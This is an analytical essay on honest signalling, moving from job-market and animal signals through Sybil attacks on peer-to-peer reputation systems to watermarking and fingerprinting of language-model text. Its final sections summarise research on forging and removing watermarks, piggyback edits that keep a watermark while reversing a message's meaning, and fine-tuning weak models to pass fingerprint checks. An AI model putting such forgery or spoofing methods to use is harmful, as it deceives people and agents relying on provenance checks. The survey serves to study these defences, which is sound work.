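In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal separates genuine bearers from pretenders. In his model, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education of level y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else.

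A worker who does not study therefore gets 1. Workers who study get the following, after subtracting the cost:

| Required education | Less productive worker | More productive worker | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| **1.5** | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| **2.5** | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

Education separates the two types only if the required level is between 1 and 2. The general condition is

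cost to genuine bearers < gain from being accepted < cost to pretenders.

When the required level of education is 1.5, the gain from reaching it is 1, and the cost is 0.75 for more productive workers and 1.5 for less productive ones. Education is then an honest signal of productivity, even though it doesn't make anyone more productive in the model. It may also be a waste. If half the workers are of each type and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 1.25 after the cost of education, so everyone is worse off.

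The biologist Alan Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, extended this kind of reasoning to signals that vary by degrees, such as the courtship displays of male animals. His condition is that the fitness a male loses by advertising a little more, relative to what he gains from a better assessment, must be smaller for a good male than for a poor one. Suppose that a bigger display squares a male's chance of survival and doubles the number of mates he gets if he survives. A male with a survival chance of 0.8 drops to 0.64, but with twice the mates his fitness rises from 0.8 to 1.28. A male with a survival chance of 0.2 drops to 0.04, and even with twice the mates his fitness falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

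### Keeping fakers out or outgrowing them

Faking is harder to deter in the donation game than in the job market in one respect, because fakers gain more from acceptance than genuine members do. With b = 3 and c = 1, a member who meets another member gains 2, while a faker gains 3. When everyone accepts the marker, it separates the two only if carrying it lowers a member's payoff by less than 2 per encounter and a faker's by more than 3.

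The earlier inequality for rare fakers is less demanding. When the marker is free for members and every fake works, k only has to be greater than 1. The two conditions give different answers when k is between 1 and 3:

| Faking cost k | Faker's payoff | Does an outsider gain by faking? | Do fakers outgrow members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| **2** | 1 | Yes | No |
| **3.5** | −0.5 | No | No |

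If faking reduces a faker's payoff by 2, fakers get 1 and members get 2, so fakers leave fewer offspring and remain rare. That may be enough when the marker is inherited, but an outsider who can choose will still fake, because outsiders who don't fake get nothing. Members then depend on selection to remove fakers faster than new ones arrive. If faking reduces the payoff by more than 3, outsiders have no reason to fake.

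Better recognition lowers this threshold. If members accept only half of the fakes, a faker expects to gain 1.5, so any faking cost above 1.5 makes faking a net loss.

### The handicap principle and its critics

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that an extravagant ornament, such as a peacock's plumage, is reliable because it is a burden. A male that survives with this handicap demonstrates his quality. Zahavi also argued that all signals must burden the signaller to be reliable. Many biologists rejected this handicap principle until Grafen published his model and concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

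Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea, which Zahavi proposed in 1977, that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display lowers a weak male's fitness more than a strong male's. Honesty then depends on how much fitness a cheat would lose rather than how much honest males actually lose, so no male has to waste anything.

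A cost to members is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a marker honest. The separating condition sets an upper limit on that cost but no lower limit. In the donation game, a marker that is free for members and costs fakers 3.5 is honest. A robe that costs everyone 1 is not, because fakers still gain 2 by wearing it.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed the first half of this claim by finding honest equilibria with no signalling cost in Grafen's own signalling game. Penn and Számadó explain that Grafen had ruled these out by assuming that the lowest-quality males have zero cost at equilibrium, which leaves all better males with a positive cost. Grafen later accepted that honest signals can have low costs. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018), which he co-wrote, concludes that such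 signals can be stable if faking would be costly enough or bring little enough benefit.

Experimental evidence supports this. *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023) describes a signalling game with human players in which honest signals were costly, free or profitable. Players were honest in all three cases as long as the different types of player faced different trade-offs. Számadó and colleagues expect dishonesty when the trade-offs are the same, as when an edible butterfly can produce a toxic species' wing pattern as easily as the toxic species can.

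The critics are right about the main point, but part of the dispute is over what "handicap" means. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, notes that Zahavi used the term for several distinct ideas and that some researchers took Grafen's model as the new standard for interpreting it. Those researchers could accept most of the criticism without changing their models.

### Ways to make faking costly

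Sometimes a signal is a greater burden for pretenders because of what they want. In *Why aren’t we all hutterites* (2003), named after a Christian group that lives communally, Richard Sosis discusses the theory that religious rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment. Suppose that membership of a congregation has a benefit of 5, and that attending its long services is a burden of 6 for a non-believer but only 3 for a believer, who values prayer for its own sake. Only believers would then attend.

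Other traits are physically impossible to fake. Biologists call these indices, a term Spence also used for visible traits that people cannot change, such as age. Toads and stags are standard examples, since their calls indicate their body size and a small animal supposedly cannot sound like a large one. But the stag example is disputed. Penn and Számadó report that Nur and Hasson thought weak stags could roar but would lose more fitness by doing so. In that case the roar would be a signal that reduces pretenders' fitness more, rather than an index.

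A mark that takes years to acquire, such as an accent, deters outsiders who do not plan to stay. Suppose an outsider loses 300 points by learning the local accent and gains 3 points from each meeting with a helpful local. A trader who expects 20 such meetings would gain only 60 points, so learning the accent would not be worthwhile. Someone who expects more than 100 meetings has a reason to learn it, but over that many meetings locals have plenty of time to find out how that person behaves.

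The cooperative act can also produce the mark, as when the protein that holds yeast cells together also identifies them. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) simulates quorum sensing, in which microbes release a chemical and respond to its concentration. Cooperators in the model produce some of this signal without using extra resources, while liars must use resources to make it. Liars appeared only when signalling and responding both took few resources, and even then were extremely rare. The result depends on the assumption that cooperation is always visible, which is more plausible for some kinds of help than for others.

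If fakes take no effort to make, members can punish the fakers they catch. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment in which researchers altered the facial stripes of a cooperative fish. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as untreated fish, and those with paler stripes received 1.5 times as much, so the other fish punished signals that were too weak as well as too strong. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models populations in which only punishment keeps signals honest, and finds that signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough. The punishment must be harsher when members catch fakers less often. In the donation game, if they catch one faker in four after helping, the penalty must exceed 12 to outweigh an average gain of 3.

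Secrets can serve as marks too, but an eavesdropper who hears a password can use it. It is safer for members to prove they know a secret without revealing it, for example by answering a series of fresh questions that only someone with the secret can reliably answer. An outsider with an even chance of guessing each answer has less than one chance in a million of getting 20 right in a row. Digital signatures rely on a similar idea. They are easy to make with the right key and practically impossible to make without it, so they are honest signals without being a handicap. But anyone who steals or borrows the key can use it as easily as its owner.

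### Sacrifice in religious communes

Groups with strict rules can be used to test whether demanding membership requirements promote cooperation. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone asks why some religious groups thrive despite strange rules and seemingly inefficient prohibitions. He treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when others take part fully. People who contribute little can spoil it for the rest, and a congregation cannot easily detect them. Rules about dress or food make life outside the group harder for members. This keeps out people who want the group's benefits without contributing much, and encourages those who join to spend more of their time and money on the group.

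Iannaccone later helped test the argument in a laboratory experiment, which Oxford University Press (2013) describes on its blog. Participants could keep their money or contribute it to a group fund, which multiplied it for everyone's benefit. They could also choose which group to join. In "high sacrifice" groups, each dollar a participant kept was worth only 55 cents.

Suppose a contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar contributed. Keeping the dollar then brings an extra 50 cents in an ordinary group but only 5 cents in a high-sacrifice group. The rule costs nothing to someone who contributes everything, so it meets the separating condition. In the experiment, free riders tended to avoid the high-sacrifice groups, and the lower value of private money encouraged those who joined to contribute more. Because religious belief played no part, the experiment is good evidence that sacrifice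 can work as Iannaccone proposed.

Historical evidence is less clear. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Sosis and Bressler used a commune's lifespan as a measure of cooperation because it could not survive unless its members shared the work. The requirements ranged from giving up certain foods to celibacy and cutting ties with the outside world. Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009) discusses a graph from the study, in which religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. Communes with stricter requirements also tended to last longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

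That difference is a problem for the simplest form of the theory, because if demanding rules worked only by keeping out free riders, they should have helped secular communes too. Perhaps committed secular members found the rules as burdensome as free riders did, so the rules failed to separate the two groups. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since a commune that lasted for decades had more time to add rules and probably left more records of them.

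In a larger study, *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019) examined 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after they controlled for other factors. The commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. They note that earlier conclusions about religion usually came from comparisons without such controls. Their result does not directly contradict Iannaccone, because it concerns religion rather than the number of costly rules, and modern communes may differ from those of the nineteenth century.

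Rituals that demand sacrifice could also strengthen a group without revealing who was committed beforehand. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains them through cultural learning. In his account, people are more likely to adopt a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it, so a ritual creates some of the commitment it appears to reveal.

### Who one is and how one will act

A marker can prove someone's identity without proving that the person will help. For example, an accent shows only where a speaker grew up, and a digital signature shows only that the signer had a particular key.

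The separating condition does not remove this problem when behaviour can change. In Spence's model, a worker's productivity is fixed before the worker decides whether to study, whereas members in the donation game decide whether to help after they have acquired the marker. They can't recover what they gave up for it, so they still get 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. A demanding entry requirement may deter people who planned to cheat from the start, but not a member who later changes their mind. Members can respond with penalties, or use a mark that disappears when its bearer stops cooperating.

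Another option is to judge people by earlier help that only a trustworthy person would want to give. *Cooperating to show that you care* models a sender who can make a donation before the receiver decides whether to trust them. Senders are trustworthy if they value the receiver's welfare enough. With b = 3 and c = 1, a sender reciprocates trust only if they value each unit the receiver gains at more than a third of a unit of their own. A completely indifferent sender would gain 3 by betraying the receiver's trust, so a donation greater than 3 rules out such senders.

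Senders who care a little about the receiver are harder to deter, because they get some satisfaction from donating. If each unit donated is worth three to the receiver, then by the model's formula the donation must exceed 7 to deter a sender who values the receiver's gains at a fifth of their own, and 27 for one who values them at three tenths. The required donation grows without limit as that fraction approaches one third.

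## Markers in peer-to-peer networks and attacks with many false identities

Members of a peer-to-peer network exchange files or computing power directly, without a central server, and often with strangers they will never deal with again. Someone who downloads files but shares none uses other members' bandwidth while saving their own, much like a defector in the donation game. Feldman and Chuang survey this free-riding problem and describe a conflict between what is rational for each member and what is good for all of them. Hales (2004), in *From Selfish Nodes to Cooperative Networks*, reports that most users of file-sharing networks shared nothing. The networks remained popular because a minority shared enough good files for everyone.

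Hales adapted his earlier tag simulations into an algorithm called SLAC, which lets nodes (the computers in a peer-to-peer network) behave selfishly and change their links to each other. A network could instead require software that always shares, but then it would no longer be open to anyone who can follow its protocol.

### Links that work as tags

Each node in the simulation has up to 20 links and a strategy, either cooperating or defecting. At first the links are random and every node defects. Each cycle then has four steps:

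1. Every node plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with one of its neighbours, the nodes it has links to.
2. The program picks random pairs of nodes from the whole network and compares their average payoffs, with ties settled at random.
3. The node with the lower payoff drops all its links, copies the other node's links and strategy, and adds a link to that node.
4. After copying, it switches strategy with a probability of one in a thousand. With a probability of one in a hundred, it replaces all its links with a single link to a random node.

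In SLAC, a node's links take the place of a visible tag. A node interacts only with its neighbours, and it joins a successful group by copying a member's links. Replacing its links with a single link to a random node is like mutating to a new tag.

A defector in a cooperative group scores 1.9 against each cooperator, while two cooperators score 1 each. Other nodes therefore copy the defector until the group collapses, as in the abstract tag models. Nodes in the collapsed group then copy the links of cooperators elsewhere. Here too, the tag has to change faster than the behaviour, which Hales thinks is realistic because users can reset their links more easily than they can rewrite their software.

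At least 99% of nodes became cooperators at every network size Hales tried. The main runs had up to about 20,000 nodes, and further runs with more than 100,000 gave the same result. Larger networks took no longer to reach that level. But cooperation could start easily in these runs, because a lone cooperator among defectors got almost the same payoff as they did. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator would instead lose 1 in every meeting.

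Hales also tested SLAC on a simulated file search. Each node could process 100 queries per cycle, divided between sending its own and answering those of others. When the division was random and fixed, nodes sent about 49 queries and found about 20 files per cycle. With SLAC, nodes became more selfish for the first few cycles, but then sent fewer queries and typically found more than 30 files. Hales and Edmonds (2005), in *Applying a socially inspired technique (tags) to improve cooperation in P2P networks*, developed this work into a series of three simulations, from an abstract tag model to file sharing. They stress that peers need not store information about whom to trust.

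### Reconnecting the groups

SLAC produces cooperation by breaking the network into pieces. Hales and Arteconi (2005) found in *Friends for Free* that the largest connected group stayed at about 150 nodes however big the network was. In a network of 64,000 nodes, that is less than 0.25%, so most pairs of nodes could not reach each other, even through intermediaries.

In their successor algorithm, SLACER, a node that copies another node drops each of its old links with a probability of 0.9, instead of dropping them all. The few remaining links connect the groups. In networks of 2,000 to 64,000 nodes, SLACER reached 98% cooperation within about 40 cycles of the time SLAC took. Almost every node then belonged to one connected network, and most pairs of nodes could reach each other through chains of cooperators. When Hales and Arteconi replaced half of the nodes with defectors at once, cooperation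 recovered within a few cycles.

Keeping more of the old links weakened cooperation. When the probability of dropping an old link was 0.7, about 80% of nodes cooperated, and when it was 0.5, about 60% did. The groups have to be separate enough for a group with many defectors to fail without harming neighbouring groups.

### Honest reports and a fixed population

Both algorithms assume that nodes truthfully report their payoffs, links and strategies, and that other nodes copy them faithfully. A node that falsely claimed a payoff of 1,000 would win every comparison. Hales and Arteconi acknowledge that this assumption may seem to require the trust they want to create. They suggest that nodes could check another node's claims with its neighbours.

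Hales had not tested SLAC against nodes that always defect. He thought the worst threat would be a node that keeps finding cooperative groups, exploits them and moves on. Babaoglu, Arteconi and Hales (2007), in *Greedy Cheating Liars and the Fools who Believe Them*, later tested a similar algorithm with dishonest nodes. Having a certain percentage of nodes that lied for their own gain could even improve some measures of performance. The network also stayed reasonably cooperative when some nodes tried to destroy cooperation, as long as there weren't too many of them.

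In the SLAC and SLACER simulations, the population is fixed, so defection spreads only when other nodes mutate or copy a defector. On the internet, a defector can open more accounts, so it is hard to guarantee that there won't be many defectors.

### One defector with ten identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating false identities. Suppose 20 cooperators form a group, with b = 3 and c = 1. In each round, every member asks another member at random for help. On average each receives help once and gives it once, for a payoff of 2. Now a defector joins under one or more names. Each of its identities asks a random cooperator for help in every round and refuses all requests.

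| False identities | Average payoff of each cooperator | Total payoff of the defector |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | – |
| **1** | 1.85 | 3 |
| **10** | 0.81 | 30 |
| **20** | −0.03 | 60 |

With 10 false identities, about a third of the cooperators' requests go to the defector and get no answer. On average, each cooperator also helps a false identity every second round. With 20 false identities, the cooperators would be better off leaving the group.

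The earlier calculation of when a marker keeps working assumed that fakers are rare. In an evolutionary model, a defector must do well before it can multiply, but where new identities are free, a single party can immediately create enough of them to outnumber the genuine bearers.

### Why strangers are hard to count

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether a computer can tell from messages alone that two identities belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the only direct proof is for the two identities to simultaneously do more than one party could do alone. For example, the computer could send each identity a different puzzle that takes a lot of calculation to solve but little to check, and set a time limit.

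Douceur showed that such tests have several weaknesses:

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. A machine with 500 times its resources can therefore pass as 500 parties.
- If the tests take place one after another, a single machine can pass as any number of parties, because it can reuse its resources for each test.
- If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, an attacker that controls enough of them can vouch for as many more as it likes.
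- If honest nodes do their testing at different times, even a weak machine can collect several identities. With 1,000 honest nodes and ten vouchers required for acceptance, it could present a different identity to each set of ten nodes and end up with 100.

To prevent the attack, all parties would need nearly equal resources, and everybody would have to test all identities at the same time. Where nodes accept identities that other nodes vouch for, each identity would also need more nodes vouching for it than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. Real networks are unlikely to do better, since his model otherwise favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives.

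The argument also applies to AI agents, because it depends on messages and resources rather than on who or what writes the messages. An operator can run one model under a thousand names. Computing power limits how many of these agents can run at once, but the same hardware can run them in turn, just as one computer can solve puzzles for many identities if the puzzles are set one after another. Cryptographic signatures alone do not solve this problem, since one party can create any number of keys.

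According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack. The authority must ensure that each party gets only one identity, which in practice requires manual or in-person checks. These are expensive and may be too slow for a large system. The authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates the addresses, and Douceur warns that a change in how addresses work could remove the protection.

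### Entry fees and distrust of newcomers

A network can also charge a fee for each identity. If members of the example group take five rounds to expose a false identity, it brings in 15, so the fee must exceed 15. A cooperator who gains 2 per round then needs at least eight rounds to earn the fee back, so someone who wants only one or two files will stay away. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) point out that fees exclude people who would gain little from joining, even though admitting them costs the network almost nothing. They consider slow registration worse in one respect, because the time is wasted, whereas a fee goes to somebody.

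Traupman mentions that a network could also make new accounts harder to create by requiring newcomers to complete a computation or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated sign-ups. A CAPTCHA is of little use in a network whose legitimate members are programs.

Without a fee, the network can treat newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick study a large population in which players meet at random and newcomers replace those who leave each period. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and everyone can see the full record of every name. Players can sustain full cooperation under permanent names by refusing to help anyone who misbehaved in the previous period, but if names are free, a player can defect and come back as a newcomer with a clean record.

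Suppose newcomers must spend one period helping established players without getting help in return. An established player who defects gets 2 instead of 1. But if it then changes its name, it gets −1 instead of 1 in the next period, so it gains by defecting only if it is likely to leave soon. The disadvantage is that honest newcomers also start with −1.

A gentler rule would be to distrust newcomers only if an established player misbehaved in the previous period. This rule also makes full cooperation possible, but a single mistake or malicious act triggers the distrust. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a small share of players are malicious, or players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population can achieve substantially more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers does. They conclude that when people can change names easily, some cooperation is unavoidably lost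 to this distrust.

But their model gives each player only one name at a time. A Sybil attacker with ten identities could lose 1 on each as a newcomer and then gain 2 on each by defecting once, for a total profit of 10. Preventing this would require newcomers to lose at least as much as a single defection brings in, which makes joining harder for honest people too.

Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym in each community. Encryption keeps the pseudonym separate from the person's real name, so members can build a reputation without revealing who they are. But the issuer has to make sure that nobody gets two pseudonyms in the same community, so the scheme still needs a trusted authority.

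### Reputations that depend on who is asking

SybilGuard, a protocol by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, defends against false identities by using a network of trust relationships between people. An attacker may create thousands of identities and link them to each other, but they will have few links to honest users, whose trust is hard to win. SybilGuard uses this scarcity of links to limit how many of the false identities honest users accept. The protection depends on people being careful about whom they trust, and someone who knows few other users may have trouble getting in. The links in SLACER would not work for this purpose, because nodes give them freely to strangers. Hales and Arteconi wanted to do without existing human friendships, but an attacker's links to honest users are scarce because making friends takes effort.

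Reputation systems can use records of past help in a similar way. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of reports, not on the nodes' names. An attacker can then copy the entire network with false identities that report the same dealings with each other. The copy of the most respected node has the same score as the original, although it has never helped anyone.

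Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions, in which the score depends on a starting point such as the node requesting it, can resist such attacks. One method, maximum flow, treats past help like a system of pipes. If a defector has done 5 units of work for Ann, at most 5 units of trust can flow from Ann to the defector. However much its ten false identities praise each other, none of them can score more than 5 with Ann if their only connection to her is through the defector.

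All ten identities can score 5, though. If that is enough for Ann to help someone, she will help all of them, and the defector can always add more. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that limiting each identity's score isn't enough. They add up the scores of all the attacker's identities and compare the total with what the attacker earned through real work. Maximum flow fails by this standard because the total can grow without limit while the work stays the same.

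Stannat and colleagues also dispute a 2011 result by Seuken and Parkes that any reputation system with three reasonable properties lets an attacker get infinitely more work out of the network than it puts in. They argue that the proof did not properly count the work an attacker must first do for honest nodes, and that the result no longer holds once this work is counted. They propose stricter requirements that would keep the attacker's return in proportion to its work. An attacker could still receive more work than it did, but it could not receive an unlimited amount without doing an unlimited amount itself.

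Scores that depend on which peer computes them can also be unfair to honest peers. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) describes a protocol in which each peer rates others by how much they have helped it, directly or through intermediaries. Selfish peers gradually lose their links and with them their access to help. But if two honest peers have helped only each other, a third peer with no connection to either may give them no credit, because it can't distinguish them from two false identities vouching for each other.

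## Watermarks, fingerprints and self-recognition as markers for AI agents

An AI agent that meets a stranger may have only the stranger's text to judge it by. Many agents run on large language models, and their text can contain clues about which model produced it. A developer can build a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into a model's text. Someone who questions a model can look for a characteristic pattern in its answers, called a fingerprint. A model might also be able to recognise its own writing. For any of these to work as a marker, other agents must be able to read it, and it must predict cooperation and be hard to fake.

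### A watermark made of favoured words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often has 50,000 or more to choose from. At each step it gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed adding three steps before the pick:

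1. A fixed formula turns the previous token into a random-looking number, which is always the same for the same token.
2. This number determines how the program divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, for example of equal size.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

With δ = 2, the weight of each green token rises by a factor of about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely before, the program now picks the green one 88% of the time. But if "Obama" is red and has a 99.9% probability after "Barack", and a green token has the remaining 0.1%, the program still picks "Obama" more than 99% of the time, so the watermark rarely forces a bad choice.

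Anyone who knows the formula can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. In a text of T tokens written without the watermark, about half should be green. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count, G, is above that:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

An unmarked text of 200 tokens is expected to contain 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues required a z-score above 4, which takes at least 129 green tokens. According to the formula, about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 would reach this by chance. In their experiment, watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.4, and 98.4% passed. Most of the failures had predictable wording, often because the model was reproducing text it had memorised.

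*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the z-score test flags unmarked text as watermarked more often than the formula predicts. Repeated phrases are another problem, because a green word pair that occurs ten times counts ten times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once.

### The watermark in Gemini

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermarking scheme that Google introduced in its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. In a version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates using the model's normal probabilities and pairs them at random. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties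 settled at random, and the final winner becomes the next token.

The detector averages these scores over the whole text. Ordinary text should average about 0.5. When two different tokens meet in the tournament, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four, so the winner averages 0.75. If the wording is so predictable that both candidates are the same token, the winner's average stays at 0.5 and the match provides no evidence.

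The watermark barely affects the quality or speed of its genuine bearers' responses. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without it, and the rates of positive feedback differed by 0.01%, which chance could explain. In a separate test, a full 30-round tournament increased the time to generate each token by 0.57%.

Detectors recognise genuine watermarks much more often in some texts than in others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, set their detectors to a false-positive rate of about 1%. When models continued passages from web pages, the detectors recognised 92–100% of texts with the green-list watermark and 93–99% of those with SynthID-Text. With a different set of prompts, they recognised SynthID-Text in only 113 of 200 texts. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that its detectors recognised only 30% of texts with the green-list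 watermark and 20% of those with SynthID-Text. Its SynthID-Text detector also mistook 5.4% of unmarked texts for watermarked ones, including a standard sentence for typing practice.

### Why short messages are weak evidence

The average z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. If about 80% of tokens are green, as in the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the average z-score is 8.4 for 200 tokens but only 2.7 for 20. A 20-token message passes the test only if at least 19 tokens are green, which happens about 7% of the time if each token independently has an 80% chance of being green.

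Lowering the threshold helps more watermarked messages pass, but it also lets in more unmarked text. If 15 green tokens out of 20 are enough, about 80% of watermarked messages pass, and so does one in 50 unmarked messages. An agent without the watermark that could write 50 versions of its message and check each one would have about a two-in-three chance of finding one that passes.

These figures are optimistic for agents, whose messages are often predictable as well as short. A reply that accepts a price and confirms a delivery date leaves little room to choose green words. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, which also weakens the watermark. Agents could combine the evidence from many messages, but the marker would then be little use to strangers who exchange only a few.

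### Who can read a watermark and what it identifies

Agents can use a watermark as a marker only if they can detect it. *WaterJudge* (2024) suggests that models that divide text into tokens the same way could share a watermark, which would make it detectable across all of them. With the green-list scheme, however, an outsider who can rebuild the lists to check a text for the watermark can also forge it by choosing green words.

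A company can instead keep the key secret and check texts on request. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Gemini gives only a yes-or-no result for SynthID-Text. A forger learns less from this than from a score, but with unlimited checks can still submit drafts until one passes.

Even a perfectly secure watermark identifies only the service that generated the text, not the instructions the agent was given. If a cheat uses Gemini to write its messages, those messages carry a genuine watermark, just as an amoeba that avoids the stalk can still have a genuine surface protein. The watermark could predict cooperation only if the company also kept uncooperative agents off its service.

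A cheat can also change the meaning of a genuine text. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" attacks, which alter a few words and leave the watermark detectable. In the example with 200 tokens, a cheat could turn a promise into a refusal by changing five. That would turn at most ten green tokens red, because each token also determines the lists for the next one, and the average z-score would fall only from 8.4 to 7.0.

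### Removing a watermark is different from forging one

Much of the research on watermark attacks is about removal, since people who misuse a model may want to hide where their text came from. An agent that removes its own watermark does not become a faker, because it also gives up the help that goes to bearers. Removal hurts cooperation mainly when it is accidental, for example when a program rewrites an honest agent's message in transit. This lowers a, the rate at which others accept genuine markers.

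Rewriting a text usually removes its watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reports that paraphrasing erased every green-list watermark the detector had found, and 58 of 59 SynthID-Text watermarks. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 192 texts that carried a detectable SynthID-Text watermark, and 178 lost it.

Forgery creates fakers, and its success depends heavily on the method. Li and colleagues tested two forgery methods on four versions of the green-list watermark, with 100 forged texts for each combination. Detectors accepted 98–100% of the forgeries made by one method but only 0–1% of those made by the other. They accepted 56–80% of the genuine watermarked texts in the same tests. The successful forgeries were probably accepted more often than genuine texts because they used favoured tokens more consistently.

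Only 47–64% of the successful method's texts both passed the detector and met a modest standard of quality. Each batch of 100 texts took 11–12 hours, not counting preparation, and the forger had to submit about 20,000 queries. The forger also needed to see the scores that the watermarked model gave to possible tokens, and a company can keep those scores secret.

Other forgery methods need less. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports strong results against six watermarking schemes using only 100 pairs of human-written texts and watermarked paraphrases, without access to the detector. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a method that matches an earlier one's results with 2,000 watermarked texts instead of 10,000. Anyone who can use a watermarked chatbot could collect 2,000 texts.

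The measured rates can go into the earlier inequality, a(b − c) > sb − k, where s is the rate at which others accept fakes and k is what a faker loses by forging the mark. In one test by Li and colleagues, a was 0.80 and s was 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, true bearers average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a rare faker averages 3 − k. True bearers therefore do better only if k exceeds 1.4 per encounter, nearly half the benefit of being helped. Seven minutes of computing per text might be enough to protect a trivial favour, but not a valuable one. The value of k would also fall over time, since a forger can reuse what it has learned about the watermark.

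Agents could protect themselves by also rejecting badly written messages. In that test, this would lower s to 0.47, and a faker would average 1.41 even if forging took no effort. True bearers would average slightly more, as long as none of their own messages were rejected for poor writing.

### Identifying a model by its answers

Unlike a watermark, a natural fingerprint doesn't require the developer's help. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced a method that asks an unknown model a few carefully chosen questions, then uses a trained classifier to match the answers to a known model. The questions can be as direct as "Which model are you?" Any agent could use such a test if the other agent will answer questions first.

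Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that LLMmap's classifier, which distinguishes 52 models, correctly identified three of them 81–92% of the time. The classifier does worse when developers have altered a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test in which LLMmap tried to identify the original models behind 22 derived ones. Using eight questions, it ranked the correct original first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11.

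A stricter test checks whether a service is running exactly the model it advertises. Companies that sell access to models could save money by secretly substituting a weaker one. Model Equality Testing (MET) measures whether the service's answers differ from those of a trusted copy of the model by more than chance would explain. This strictness can be a drawback when a company runs the right model in a compressed form, with its numbers rounded to save memory (quantization). If the rounding changes the answers noticeably, MET may reject the model, while a classifier that only looks for the closest match may still accept it.

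### Weak models that pass as strong ones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a company could cheat these checks by fine-tuning a weak model to imitate a stronger one. They did this for three model families, using a technique that adjusts only a small number of parameters and so needs relatively little compute. The company in their scenario knew how the test worked and what kind of questions to expect, but not the exact questions. They also tested LLM-idiosyncrasies, a classifier trained on answers to ordinary requests. The table gives the share of tests in which each method accepted the model as the strong one.

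| Test | Strong model | Weak model | Weak model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLMmap** | 81–92% | 4–12% | 76–95% |
| **LLM-idiosyncrasies** | 77–99% | 7–29% | 59–71% |
| **MET** | 97–100% | 7–43% | 23–60% |

LLMmap accepted one imitator more often than the model it imitated. MET resisted imitation best, but it accepted one of the weak models 43% of the time even without fine-tuning, so it was not very good at telling that model apart from the one being imitated.

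The imitators acquired the marker without the capability it was supposed to indicate. One scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about the same as before fine-tuning. The model it imitated scored 59%.

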